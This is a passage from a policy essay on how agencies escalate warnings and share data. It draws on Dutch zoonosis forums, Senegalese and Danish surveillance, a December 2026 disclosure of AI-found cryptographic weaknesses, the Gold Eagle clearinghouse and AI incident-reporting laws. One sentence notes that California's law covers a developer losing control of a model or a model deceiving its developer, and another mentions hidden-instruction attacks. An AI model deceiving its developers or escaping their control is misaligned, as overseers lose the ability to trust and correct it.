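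The forum's legal basis is a collaboration agreement that sets out what each member contributes, how the forum collects signals, how often it meets and who pays. Both ministries must approve any change. By 2022 they had updated the agreement once, to make some sections more detailed.

When the forum sees a possible threat to public health, its chair informs the chair of a response team if the threat meets at least one of four criteria:

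- a known zoonosis is occurring more often or more severely;
- doctors or vets cannot easily treat the disease;
- the zoonosis is new or emerging;
- the outbreak is causing social unrest.

Because meeting one criterion is enough, the forum should miss few real dangers but will raise more false alarms. That is a good trade-off at this stage, since a false alarm leads to little more than a meeting. Ministers have to respond to a frightened public even when experts see little danger, so the criterion about unrest is justified even though it may look unscientific.

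The response team chooses the first practical steps, such as warning doctors or taking more samples. If a crisis develops quickly and existing guidelines don't cover it, the director of the national Centre for Infectious Disease Control convenes an outbreak management team. This team advises the health and agriculture ministers together, so neither can claim to have received different advice. The article doesn't mention a rule for settling a disagreement between the ministers.

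From June 2011 to December 2021 the forum assessed 390 signals, or about three a month. Van der Giessen and colleagues do not report how many of these went to the response team or how many dangers the forum missed, so its error rate is unknown. They work for the institutes that take part in the system, so their conclusion that it adds value is an insiders' judgement, and they do not compare the Netherlands with a country that lacks such a system. The dates and decisions in their four case studies are better evidence than this conclusion.

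West Nile virus is the most favourable case. In August 2020, researchers found the virus in a migratory bird and in mosquitoes near Utrecht. The response team recommended testing more animals, checking blood donors, and reviewing patients with unexplained neurological illness. In October, doctors identified the first person known to have caught the virus in the Netherlands, and later seven more. Before the Q fever epidemic, the first signs had also appeared in animals, but the agriculture ministry declined to pay for a survey.

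### Infected mink and imported dogs

In the spring of 2020, people infected farmed mink with the virus that causes COVID-19. The agriculture ministry immediately required farmers to report infections, a step that had taken more than eight months with Q fever. It also banned visitors to mink farms and the transport of mink and their manure. Researchers investigated the first infected farms, and the outbreak team used their findings to advise the ministers. On 3 June, within weeks of the first reports, the two ministries decided to cull all mink on infected farms.

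The virus kept spreading between farms. On 28 August the government decided that every mink farm had to stop production before the next season, and keeping mink for fur has been illegal since January 2021.

The structure produced a joint decision quickly, but under unusually easy conditions. The country was already in a pandemic, so nobody had to persuade the health experts that the virus was dangerous. Dutch law also already required mink farming to end in 2024, so the government was closing the industry a few years early. Goat farmers, who expected to stay in business, had more to lose in 2009.

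The dog case moved much more slowly. In November 2016 a laboratory isolated *Brucella canis*, a bacterium that can also infect people, from a sick dog that had come from Romania nine months earlier. It was the first detection in the Netherlands. Over the next two years investigators traced 18 infected dogs, which had been in the country for an average of 11 months before showing symptoms.

Veterinary experts wanted immediate follow-up and strict limits on importing infected dogs. Medical experts were less alarmed because they knew of no human cases and judged the risk to the general public low. In December 2017, thirteen months after the first case, an expert panel met to assess the risk.

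The panel asked officials to tell doctors and laboratories that there was no accurate test for the infection in humans. Without one, the absence of known patients was weak evidence that nobody was infected. The medical experts may still have been right about the risk, but part of their case rested on evidence that doctors had no reliable way to collect. The agriculture ministry's case had a similar weakness during the Q fever epidemic.

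A disease new to the country seems to meet the criterion for a new zoonosis from the first day. The criteria determine whether the forum's chair must pass on a warning, but the article mentions no deadline for acting on it. Van der Giessen and colleagues suggest that clearer criteria or a shared tool for rapid risk assessment could help when experts from different fields disagree.

Britain's Human Animal Infections and Risk Surveillance group (HAIRS), which grew out of the BSE crisis, brings together officials from human health, animal health and food safety each month. It works through a fixed series of questions about whether an infection can reach people, how likely that is and how serious it would be. A vet and a doctor who disagree can at least identify the question on which they differ. HAIRS publishes the results but can't order anyone to act.

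Van der Giessen and colleagues report that these are the only two formal groups of their kind in Europe, and that each government set one up after a crisis. They recommend setting up such groups when there is no crisis, because trust between the members takes time to build.

### What other fields agree in advance

AI developers publish safety policies that set out what they will do if a model becomes capable of causing serious harm. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026) argues that these policies concentrate on preventing harm through tests, conditions for release and limits on use. They leave open how companies and governments would act together if prevention failed. A company may know what it would do when a model crosses the company's threshold, but a hospital or another developer has no way to plan around that response.

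Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. Everyone benefits when companies prepare together, but the company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the cost. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments on climate cooperation, players who didn't know the threshold for catastrophe contributed too little to prevent it, even though they all wanted to.

The paper borrows a coordination device from each of three older fields:

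| Field | What participants agree in advance | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure protection | Who leads | Each sector has a lead agency with permanent channels to the companies in it |
| International Health Regulations | How fast to report | A country has 48 hours to assess an urgent event, then 24 hours to notify the WHO if it may be an international emergency |
| Nuclear safety | What words to use | Officials rate events on a seven-level scale that their foreign colleagues already understand |

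A reporting deadline or a common scale would have helped with *Brucella canis*, because the experts disagreed about how urgent it was and nothing forced them to settle the question quickly.

Mengesha proposes a *Scenario Response Registry* for AI. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for responding to them. Each plan would specify what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would then compare the plans. It might find that a hospital intended to switch to a second AI supplier that planned to shut down in the same emergency. Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation or access to government contracts, and a company that ignored its own trigger could forfeit a bond.

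The registry is only a proposal, and Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file plans they do not intend to carry out. The paper suggests that transparency might improve coordination substantially even without legal commitments. The Dutch experience gives some reason to doubt this, because during the Q fever epidemic each ministry knew what the other wanted and action still took years.

Naming a lead agency is not enough either if the agency doesn't understand the risk. In December 2024 GAO reviewed the first AI risk assessments that lead agencies had prepared for their sectors under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. None fully covered the six activities that GAO considers the foundation of a sound assessment. All of them identified uses of AI in their sector, but none fully measured a risk by combining how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. Without that measurement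 an agency cannot tell which risk to deal with first. GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security quickly improve its guidance to the agencies, and the department agreed.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the requirement to repeat the assessments every year. The lead agencies still have a general legal duty to help assess risks to their sectors. Executive Order 14409 took a different approach in June 2026, with classified tests of the models themselves. Those tests can show that a model can break into a network, but not which hospitals would have to turn patients away.

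### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography uses mathematics to keep data secret and to verify who sent it. The companies said in a joint statement that their researchers made the discoveries separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026).

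The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no single company can fix them by updating its product. Organisations have to move to *post-quantum* cryptography, a newer set of standards that uses different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but they have brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

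Nearly every sector depends on cryptography. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, phone calls, cars and city power grids among the things it protects. Hospitals also use it for patient records and connected equipment, some of which is too old to receive updates. Each sector's exposure depends on which algorithms are weak, and the companies have not named any.

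The US government was the first outsider to learn of the discoveries. The companies told it "promptly" but are withholding the exact dates. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). If the request was a response to the discoveries, the NSA knew of a problem at least a month before the public did. The agency has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause (*NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett, 2026).

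The first public warning came on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The same day, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director disclosed in a joint statement, available from the NSA, that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in use. They reminded companies in finance, energy, healthcare and other sectors of their responsibility to provide secure services. No health, finance or energy department signed the statement.

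Eight technology companies endorsed the government's advice that evening in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). At least one of them knew more than the public. The head of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said his company had received a briefing (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had also heard from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

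NIST, which sets civilian cryptographic standards, posted a statement late on 3 December, a day after the NSA spoke. NIST (2026) said it had assessed research reported by Anthropic and was confident in its post-quantum standards, and it told organisations to move to them faster. The security researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks this research was a paper on the new standards that Anthropic had published on 30 November, not the secret findings about the older standards that banks and hospitals still use. It is therefore unclear whether NIST had seen those findings.

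The two pieces of research came out within days of each other and were easy to mix up. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts appealed for calm. The price of bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply. Soghoian describes one cryptographer working out a likely target from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance. So the secrecy may have hidden less from specialists than the government hoped, while a hospital's technology manager still didn't know which machines to replace first.

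### The same warning under Dutch rules

Suppose the United States had a signalling forum for AI, with members from the developers, the NSA, CISA, NIST and the main sector regulators. Its criteria could follow the Dutch ones closely.

| Dutch criterion | Equivalent for the cryptographic weaknesses | When the case met it |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent or severe | A known type of attack becomes more effective | Unknown without technical details |
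| Hard to treat | Organisations cannot replace the affected cryptography quickly | On discovery |
| New or emerging | Experts confirm a weakness that they did not know about | On confirmation |
| Social unrest | Public alarm and falling markets | After the warning of 2 December |

The discovery would have met two criteria as soon as a second expert confirmed it, and the forum's chair would have had to alert a response team. The alert would probably have come weeks before the public warning, though the gap can't be measured because the dates are secret.

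The response team could have told one cleared official at each sector regulator which algorithms were affected without revealing how the attack worked. HHS could then have begun asking hospitals which of their machines used those algorithms, as part of a wider survey that didn't reveal the reason. Listing these machines takes a long time and requires no knowledge of the attack. It is not public whether the health, energy and finance departments received any such message before 2 December.

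An outbreak team of cryptographers, NIST staff and sector specialists could have advised on when to warn the public and what to replace first. NIST and the NSA could then have given the same advice on the same day and explained that the 30 November paper was a separate matter.

Wider sharing would have increased the risk of a leak. A leaked warning from the Dutch forum may harm a farmer unfairly, but hostile governments that learned the name of a weak algorithm would know where to point their own AI models. That is a good reason to keep the group small, but a weaker one for leaving out a sector regulator entirely, given that a foreign agency and at least one private company had already received briefings.

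The US government decides whether to disclose security flaws it knows about through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the nearest American equivalent to the Dutch forum. Under its 2017 charter, the review board normally meets monthly, and agencies have five business days to respond to a proposal. The Dutch agreement seems to lack such deadlines. The Treasury, Energy and Commerce departments have seats on the board, but the Department of Health and Human Services does not. The NSA runs the secretariat. Soghoian considers the process tilted toward secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography, so it may not have applied to this warning.

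The NSA may soon receive such warnings before anyone else. According to Geo News, it is considering security clearances for people who do such sensitive work and a requirement that AI companies show it significant code-breaking results first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or which agency would enforce them. The NSA both protects American networks and breaks foreign codes, so it has reasons both to fix a weakness and to keep it secret. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, but there is no public evidence either way. Requiring companies to notify NIST at the same time would reduce the risk that one agency decides, based on its own interests, whether a weakness is fixed.

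### Whether committees can keep pace with AI

A warning that arrives at a random time waits an average of about two weeks for a monthly meeting. If AI models' hacking abilities double every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimates, they grow by about 16% between one meeting and the next. They would grow nearly sevenfold over the thirteen months that passed before the panel on *Brucella canis* met. A month's delay is tolerable for many AI risks, but after a year's delay the experts would be discussing a model that better ones had already replaced.

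In the two slow Dutch cases, the timetable mattered less than the fact that the participants disagreed and no one had to decide by a certain date. The same monthly forum was in place for the mink and for the dogs. With Q fever, officials considered the experts' first advice the same day and still delayed. Meeting every week would not have helped much in either slow case.

Expert consensus is also a poor requirement for the first response to an AI warning. Experts will often need access to the model, and some will reasonably want to repeat the test. Meanwhile, a developer may be about to publish the model's weights, which it can never take back. *Standing authority*, a legal power that an official can use without waiting for other agencies to agree, would let the official impose a temporary measure while the experts work.

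Bank supervisors already have such authority over banks. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the European Central Bank told banks to fix AI-related weaknesses in their cyber defences by 31 October. The order covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. The central bank did not need a health or energy ministry to agree, but such an order doesn't protect a hospital that runs the same software.

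Agencies are also better at imposing deadlines on companies than on themselves. A binding rule requires American banks to report a serious breach to their regulators within 36 hours. The regulators have promised to tell banks about breaches of their own data within 72 hours, but Pape (2026) points out in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that this promise appears only in a memo that nobody can enforce. An escalation agreement between AI agencies would need binding deadlines like the one banks face.

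A simple calculation shows when a temporary measure makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is correct, *L* the harm per day if it is correct and nobody acts, and *C* the cost per day of the restriction. If the restriction prevents the harm, it is worth imposing while the experts deliberate when

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a flaw in stroke-scanning software would do $5 million of harm a day, and suspending the affected feature costs $200,000 a day. Suspension is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 4% chance of being correct, which is far less certainty than experts would need to agree that the flaw is real. The harm and the cost both grow in proportion to the time a committee spends deliberating, so a slow committee makes the temporary decision more important but doesn't change the threshold.

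A broad restriction needs much better evidence because *C* is larger. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had the authority to act within days but no public criteria for deciding whether the danger justified the disruption. After several false alarms, hospitals and banks will take the next warning less seriously.

A temporary power should therefore come with criteria like the Dutch ones and an end date. One official could suspend a feature or delay a release for two weeks, after which the measure would lapse unless a joint team renewed it. A reluctant agency could still vote against renewal, but it could no longer prevent all action by leaving a letter unanswered. An end date would also protect developers. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause in cryptography research, and neither the company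 nor the NSA has announced when the pause will end.

The joint team would need members who stay long enough to get to know each other. Van der Giessen and colleagues credit the forum's permanent representatives with building trust between the experts. CAISSI lost two directors in 2026, and officials at other agencies had little chance to get to know either of them.

No American authority can stop foreign laboratories from finding the same cryptographic weaknesses. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters, according to the Geo News report. A pause in research can at best give banks, utilities and hospitals some time to replace their cryptography. They can use that time well only if somebody tells them which systems to replace first.

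## How agencies share data with each other and with companies

To decide which machines to replace first, a hospital needs information that other organisations hold, such as a developer's test results or a classified list of weak algorithms. Escalation criteria determine who should receive a warning, but they do not require anyone to share the laboratory result, complaint or server log that prompted it.

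### Six steps from detection to use

Someone has to detect a problem and then have a duty or an incentive to report it. The report needs a common format, so that other organisations can compare it with their own records. The law has to let the recipient pass the report on. Organisations in other sectors need access to it and enough staff and time to use it.

If any one of these six steps fails, the information doesn't get through. If each step works nine times out of ten and they fail independently, a report has a 0.9⁶, or about 53%, chance of completing all six. These figures are invented, but they help explain why a new shared database can help less than expected. It may fix the format and widen access, but it won't make a farmer less afraid to report or give a hospital someone to install a software update.

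The Dutch health service did not get exact farm locations in the first year of Q fever, and outside researchers got the H5N1 sequences late and without dates or places. Both knew the data existed, so better detection would not have helped them.

### Why Senegal's ministries hold on to their data

Senegal's human, animal and environmental health services all monitor zoonoses, and a One Health platform in the prime minister's office has been responsible for coordinating them since 2017. *Data sharing for zoonoses surveillance in Senegal* (Diouf, Bordier and colleagues, 2026) investigates why the services still share so little data. Between June and September 2023, the researchers interviewed 61 people in French or Wolof, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Of these, 41 collected or managed surveillance data, 13 worked on related projects for organisations such as NGOs and international agencies, and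 7 were community workers or livestock farmers. Human health accounted for 22 of the interviewees, animal health for 15 and the environment for 11.

The first technical problem is incompatible software. Human health staff use DHIS2 and Teranga, while vets use KoboToolbox and SYLAB. The environment, sanitation and agriculture services have no formal system for collecting data, and some of their staff keep records in Excel. One animal health worker took notes on a phone and went to an internet café to print the report. Some health staff file everything twice, on paper and online, which takes more time but keeps the data available when staff go on strike.

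No regulation sets out which data a service should share, with whom and on what conditions. One health official knew that other sectors could use the data but did not know the procedure for sharing them. Researchers hold back their results until they have published, because no rule stops a better-known colleague from using them first. Someone in the environment sector said his organisation sells its data because they are so expensive to collect.

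Some of the reluctance is about power. A manager in human health refused to share data on the grounds that whoever holds them has more say in decisions. Interviewees also said human health has an advantage over animal health and the environment, which often lack money for their own priorities. A weaker ministry may therefore have even more reason to keep its data, since it has little else to bargain with.

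Managers in human health wanted more coordination between sectors, but people in other sectors were wary of it. An environment official said that neither the health ministry nor the livestock ministry could coordinate the other, and valued the platform because it sits between them. Most of the data managers agreed that the platform was well placed to organise sharing. But it has no specific budget for joint surveillance and borrows its permanent staff from the ministries. It can bring every ministry to a meeting but has not been able to establish a lasting routine for exchanging data.

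Diouf and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how many warnings failed to reach their recipients. Members of the platform's working groups helped draw up the first list of interviewees, so the sample may favor the platform more than Senegalese officials generally do. The admissions of withholding data are more convincing, because people had little to gain from making them.

Community workers and local staff were more willing to share data than officials in the capital. They complained that they rarely heard what became of their reports, and some became more involved when a project gave them regular feedback. An AI reporting system could also give regular feedback with little effort. Without it, a hospital that reports a strange result from a model will probably not report another.

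### Single-sector systems in Europe

Richer countries have similar problems. For *Steps towards operationalizing One Health approaches*, Pepin, Carlisle and colleagues (2024) interviewed 41 professionals in public health, agriculture, wildlife and the environment. Participants complained that the sectors' data systems, and the rules governing them, were incompatible. They also said officials changed jobs too often to build trust.

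*Mapping one health surveillance and networks for vector-borne disease prevention and control* (Amankwaa, Tomude and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 European surveillance systems for diseases carried by ticks and insects such as mosquitoes. No single sector can easily follow such a disease, because a tick may live in a wood, feed on a deer and then bite a hiker. Yet about three quarters of the systems had a mandate for only one sector. About ten systems covered two sectors, and about seven covered human, animal and environmental health.

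Nevertheless, 55 of the 72 systems had a mechanism for coordinating with other sectors, such as a committee or an agreement, and most exchanged data. But only just over a quarter analysed data from several sectors together. Only 12 coordinated their sampling, which is much harder than exchanging data because agencies have to agree on where to look and what to count.

Italy's surveillance of West Nile virus is one of the exceptions. It combines human cases, vets' reports, tests on wild birds and mosquito monitoring into one risk assessment, which officials use to protect the blood supply.

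Amankwaa and colleagues worked mostly from English-language documents, so Britain is overrepresented. They also found few formal evaluations, so it is unclear whether the joint systems detect outbreaks earlier. A single-sector mandate is sometimes sensible. For example, bluetongue, which several of the systems monitor, makes sheep and cattle ill but does not infect people, so a health ministry would have little to contribute.

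### Denmark's joint monitoring of antibiotics

In 1995, Denmark's health and agriculture ministries set up DANMAP, a joint system that still monitors antibiotic use and resistance in animals, food and people. The immediate worry was avoparcin, an antibiotic farmers gave to pigs and chickens to make them grow faster. It is closely related to vancomycin, which hospitals reserve for infections that few other drugs can cure, and researchers had found vancomycin-resistant bacteria in Danish livestock. Denmark banned avoparcin the same year.

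Each institute in DANMAP contributes data from its own field. Laboratories test bacteria from patients, food and healthy animals at slaughter, while other organizations record how much of each antibiotic doctors and vets use. Since 2000, a database called VetStat has recorded veterinary use for each farm. The institutes publish these data together in an annual report.

Researchers needed data on both antibiotic use and resistance to explain the effects of the avoparcin ban. In chickens, the share of one common gut bacterium that resisted vancomycin fell from about 73% in 1995 to 6% in 2000. In pigs, it hardly changed at first and fell only after farmers cut back on a different antibiotic, tylosin. The microbiologist Frank Aarestrup and colleagues explained in 2001 that the genes for resistance to the two drugs were linked in the pigs' bacteria, so tylosin use had helped vancomycin-resistant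 bacteria survive. A ministry with only the resistance data might have concluded that the ban had failed in pigs.

DANMAP probably lasted because it first informed a decision that ministers had to make and remained useful for later ones, including the end of antibiotic growth promoters and a 2010 scheme that warns pig farmers who use too many antibiotics. No institute had to give up its data or powers, and the joint report gives every contributor public credit, which the Senegalese researchers were afraid of losing. The ministries fund it themselves, so it has not depended on a foreign donor. Denmark is a small, rich country with excellent records and well-organised farmers, so the same design might work less well elsewhere. DANMAP also cannot enforce anything, and livestock MRSA, a resistant bacterium, kept spreading through most of the country's pig herds even as DANMAP documented it.

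A comparable AI report would combine the complaints that the FDA, bank supervisors and energy regulators receive about each model with figures on how widely each sector uses it. Without the usage figures, a rise in complaints from hospitals might only mean that more hospitals had bought the model. Most of the usage figures would have to come from developers.

### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

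The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 created collects a narrower range of data, on software flaws. The government launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, a date given by the law firm Steptoe. The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA and the Department of War. Its tasks are to stop organisations from scanning the same code twice, confirm that reported flaws are real, and get the most urgent fixes to the people who need them.

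Reports of software flaws, named or anonymous, enter through VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software removes duplicates and ranks the rest. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center handle those that need coordinated disclosure, in which the software's maker gets time to write a fix before the public learns of the flaw. A White House official said engineers from government and industry would also help set priorities and repair flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) lists software vendors, system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure as the intended recipients of confirmed findings.

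The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no figures. Officials told The Record that they were still building a way to share information about the flaws without leaks. As of late July, the administration had not explained how it would keep submissions confidential or decide which flaws to fix first, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

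Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported scepticism among security experts a month after Gold Eagle's launch. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, said the CERT Coordination Center did not have enough analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Dan Lorenc of the software security company Chainguard expected most people to keep reporting flaws to the software's maker first. Alex Stamos of Corridor, another security company, saw no need for the government to step in. Lorenc and Stamos work in the industry that Gold Eagle might compete with, and Chainguard has its own coordination project. The government could test Moussouris's concern by publishing how long reports wait.

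She also doubted that the Treasury was the right home, because researchers and software makers have built decades of trust with the center and have working relationships with CISA. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites its broad legal authority to receive reports of flaws that affect critical infrastructure. CISA helps run Gold Eagle, but Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that it had no visible part in the Super Intelligence Force when the president announced it. The force is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, whom CISA knows better than most of the force's members do.

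A clearinghouse helps only if someone installs the fixes. According to a security specialist in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, CISA lists more than 1,600 flaws that attackers are known to have used, and federal agencies are missing its deadlines for repairing them. He objected that "coordination does not create the engineers" who do the work. A hospital with a backlog of repairs gains little from hearing about more flaws, but it could gain a lot from a shorter list that put the dangerous ones first.

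Companies' legal protection is also temporary. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies voluntarily share threat information with the government and each other (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). It protects them from lawsuits over that sharing and gives some protection against antitrust and regulatory action. A White House official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. But a stopgap keeps the law in force only until 11 December 2026, and banks and utilities want Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Company lawyers who don't know whether the protection will soon lapse have a good reason to advise waiting.

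Gold Eagle would be a poor fit for many AI failures. It might accept a report of a hidden-instruction attack, which involves a security flaw. But a model that misreads brain scans without any attacker, or one that treats loan applicants unfairly, is outside its purpose.

### Who must report an AI incident, and to whom

Other laws cover failures of the AI models themselves. The EU's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for high-risk systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027.

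| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model's developer | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
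| California | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger |
| New York | Developers of frontier models | A new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |

The European duty for high-risk systems will have little practical effect until the rules for those systems start to apply in December 2027. It covers a wide range of harm, including serious damage to one person's health, to property or to the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. California's law is mainly about catastrophes and would probably not cover a patient harmed by a misread scan. It does cover injuries caused by stolen model weights or by a developer losing control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

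In the earlier example, a faulty update to one model affects a hospital's scan software, a bank's loans and a utility's control room. Under the European rules, the maker of the scan software would report a harmed patient through the separate system for medical devices. The provider of the utility's system would report a serious disruption to a market surveillance authority, which must immediately tell the Commission. The model's developer would have to report to the AI Office if the model posed systemic risk and the developer knew of the harm. The AI Office might therefore learn of the disruption at the utility within days, but not of the harmed patient unless the device authority chose to tell it.

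California's emergency office may, but does not have to, send reports to the federal government and other state agencies. Before doing so, it must seriously consider the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's choice of its financial regulator could help banks and insurers because the same department supervises them, but hospitals would not have that advantage.

American law has a better model for reporting cyberattacks. In 2022 Congress ordered critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents to CISA, which must pass each report to the relevant federal agencies within 24 hours. The duty depends on detailed rules that CISA failed to issue by its October 2025 deadline. Companies in several sectors also face reporting requirements that may duplicate each other, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026). A company can file the same facts with several agencies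 that never share them with each other. Requiring the first agency that receives a report to forward it to the other relevant agencies would reduce both problems.

### Developers' evidence, secrets and attackers

Vets don't need a virus owner's permission to take blood from a cow, because nobody owns the virus. Regulators can buy access to an AI model and test it, as the FDA did with milk. But they cannot see an unreleased model, the developer's internal test results or other customers' complaints. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that AI companies have to be part of information-sharing arrangements because they now have capabilities central to national security.

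Developers have reasons to be careful about what they share. After the export controls in June and the FTC's inquiries, a developer that volunteers a problem may be giving evidence against itself. Its competitors may also learn how its models work. Executive Order 14409 provides for confidentiality and intellectual property protection for models that companies submit for early review, but these protections make it harder for reviewers to share their findings with anyone else.

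Classification limits who can see the government's own evidence. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, provides for sharing the classified assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but has no similar provision for the regulators of hospitals, banks or utilities.

The largest difference between sharing reports of software flaws and sharing disease data is that attackers can use what they learn from the flaw reports. A criminal who learns of an unrepaired flaw can exploit it the same day, whereas a virus does not spread faster because a vet publishes its location. Some disease data can also be misused, since a terrorist could use research on making a pathogen more dangerous. Most outbreak reports don't carry that risk, but almost any detailed report of a software flaw is useful to an attacker.

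The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who know. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *q* of leaking, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*

If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the information, telling ten organisations gives about a 10% chance of a leak, and telling a hundred gives about 63%. Moussouris and the Congressional Research Service have both warned that a central database of flaws would attract hackers, who could get from it what they would otherwise have to steal from hundreds of companies.

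These are good arguments for telling the software's maker first, because telling one recipient can protect millions of users. They are much weaker once the fix is public, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. AI can now turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Once the fix is out, secrecy mostly harms hospitals and utilities that cannot install it and need to know how else to protect themselves. The best time to tell them is shortly before the fix is released, while they can still disconnect vulnerable machines.

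### Tiers, protected reports and intermediaries

Tiered access gives different recipients different amounts of detail. One cleared official at each regulator could see how an attack works, hospitals and utilities could learn which products to disconnect, and the public could learn how serious the danger is. The government already has some practice at this. GAO reported in 2023 that CISA and other agencies planned to make it easier to declassify and share the unclassified parts of threat information held in classified systems.

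With tiered access, whoever creates the tiers can remove the detail that matters. The Dutch map showing two digits of each farm's postcode was a kind of tiered access, and it was nearly useless for tracing patients' infections. An AI agency could make the same mistake by telling hospitals about a weak algorithm without saying which scanners use it. One remedy would be to let recipients ask for a specific missing fact and require an answer within a few days. Another would be to release the details automatically after a fixed period unless the agency holding them gives a reason to keep them secret.

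Protected reporting is meant to lower the risk people take when they report problems honestly. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA instead of the aviation regulator. NASA removes their names before sharing the reports, and the regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental breach if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

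Removing names would protect AI developers much less than it protects pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies with frontier models, and a specialist could often guess which company a report was about. Anonymity might better protect the developers' employees and the many hospitals and banks that use the models. If reporting a failure were enough to escape punishment, the protection could also shield reckless companies. A narrower rule would stop a regulator from using the report itself as evidence but leave it free to act on anything it discovered independently. The 2015 law covers cyber threats and defences against them, so extending any such protection to ordinary failures would probably require a new law.

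A trusted intermediary collects reports that organisations do not want to give to a regulator or a competitor. The CERT Coordination Center does this for software flaws and Health-ISAC for threats to hospitals. Meserole (2026), in testimony for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told Congress to build on existing mechanisms for sharing information. That would be quicker than starting again, and Gold Eagle takes the same approach by using VINCE. The forum's members agreed in 2025 to share information about flaws and threats with each other, but because AI companies fund the forum, it may find it difficult to pass on a report that would embarrass one of them.

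The Dutch Animal Health Service was an intermediary of this kind, and the confidentiality that encouraged farmers to send it samples also kept the farms' names from the doctors. An AI law could let a health or energy regulator demand the name of the company that filed a report when people were in danger, if a judge or an independent official approved the request. Some companies would report less if they knew this could happen. The intermediary would still have to tell them about the exception before they sent anything, because a company that discovered it afterwards would have little reason to report again.

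## Who pays for joint work

An intermediary that collects reports of AI failures needs paid staff to read them. Governments mostly fund single agencies for their own tasks. Joint work fits this system badly because one agency often pays while the benefit appears in another agency's budget, or in no public budget at all.

### Worth doing, but not for any one agency

Suppose that testing poultry farms for bird flu would cost $10 million a year and would save three agencies money. The figures are invented.

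| Agency | Yearly saving | Result if it paid the whole cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | $4 million | Loses $6 million |
| Health | $7 million | Loses $3 million |
| Environment | $3 million | Loses $7 million |
| All three together | $14 million | Gain $4 million |

The tests are worthwhile for the government as a whole, but an agency that looks only at its own budget will not pay for them. If *C* is the cost and *bᵢ* is the saving of agency *i*, this happens when each *bᵢ* is smaller than *C* but their sum is larger than *C*.

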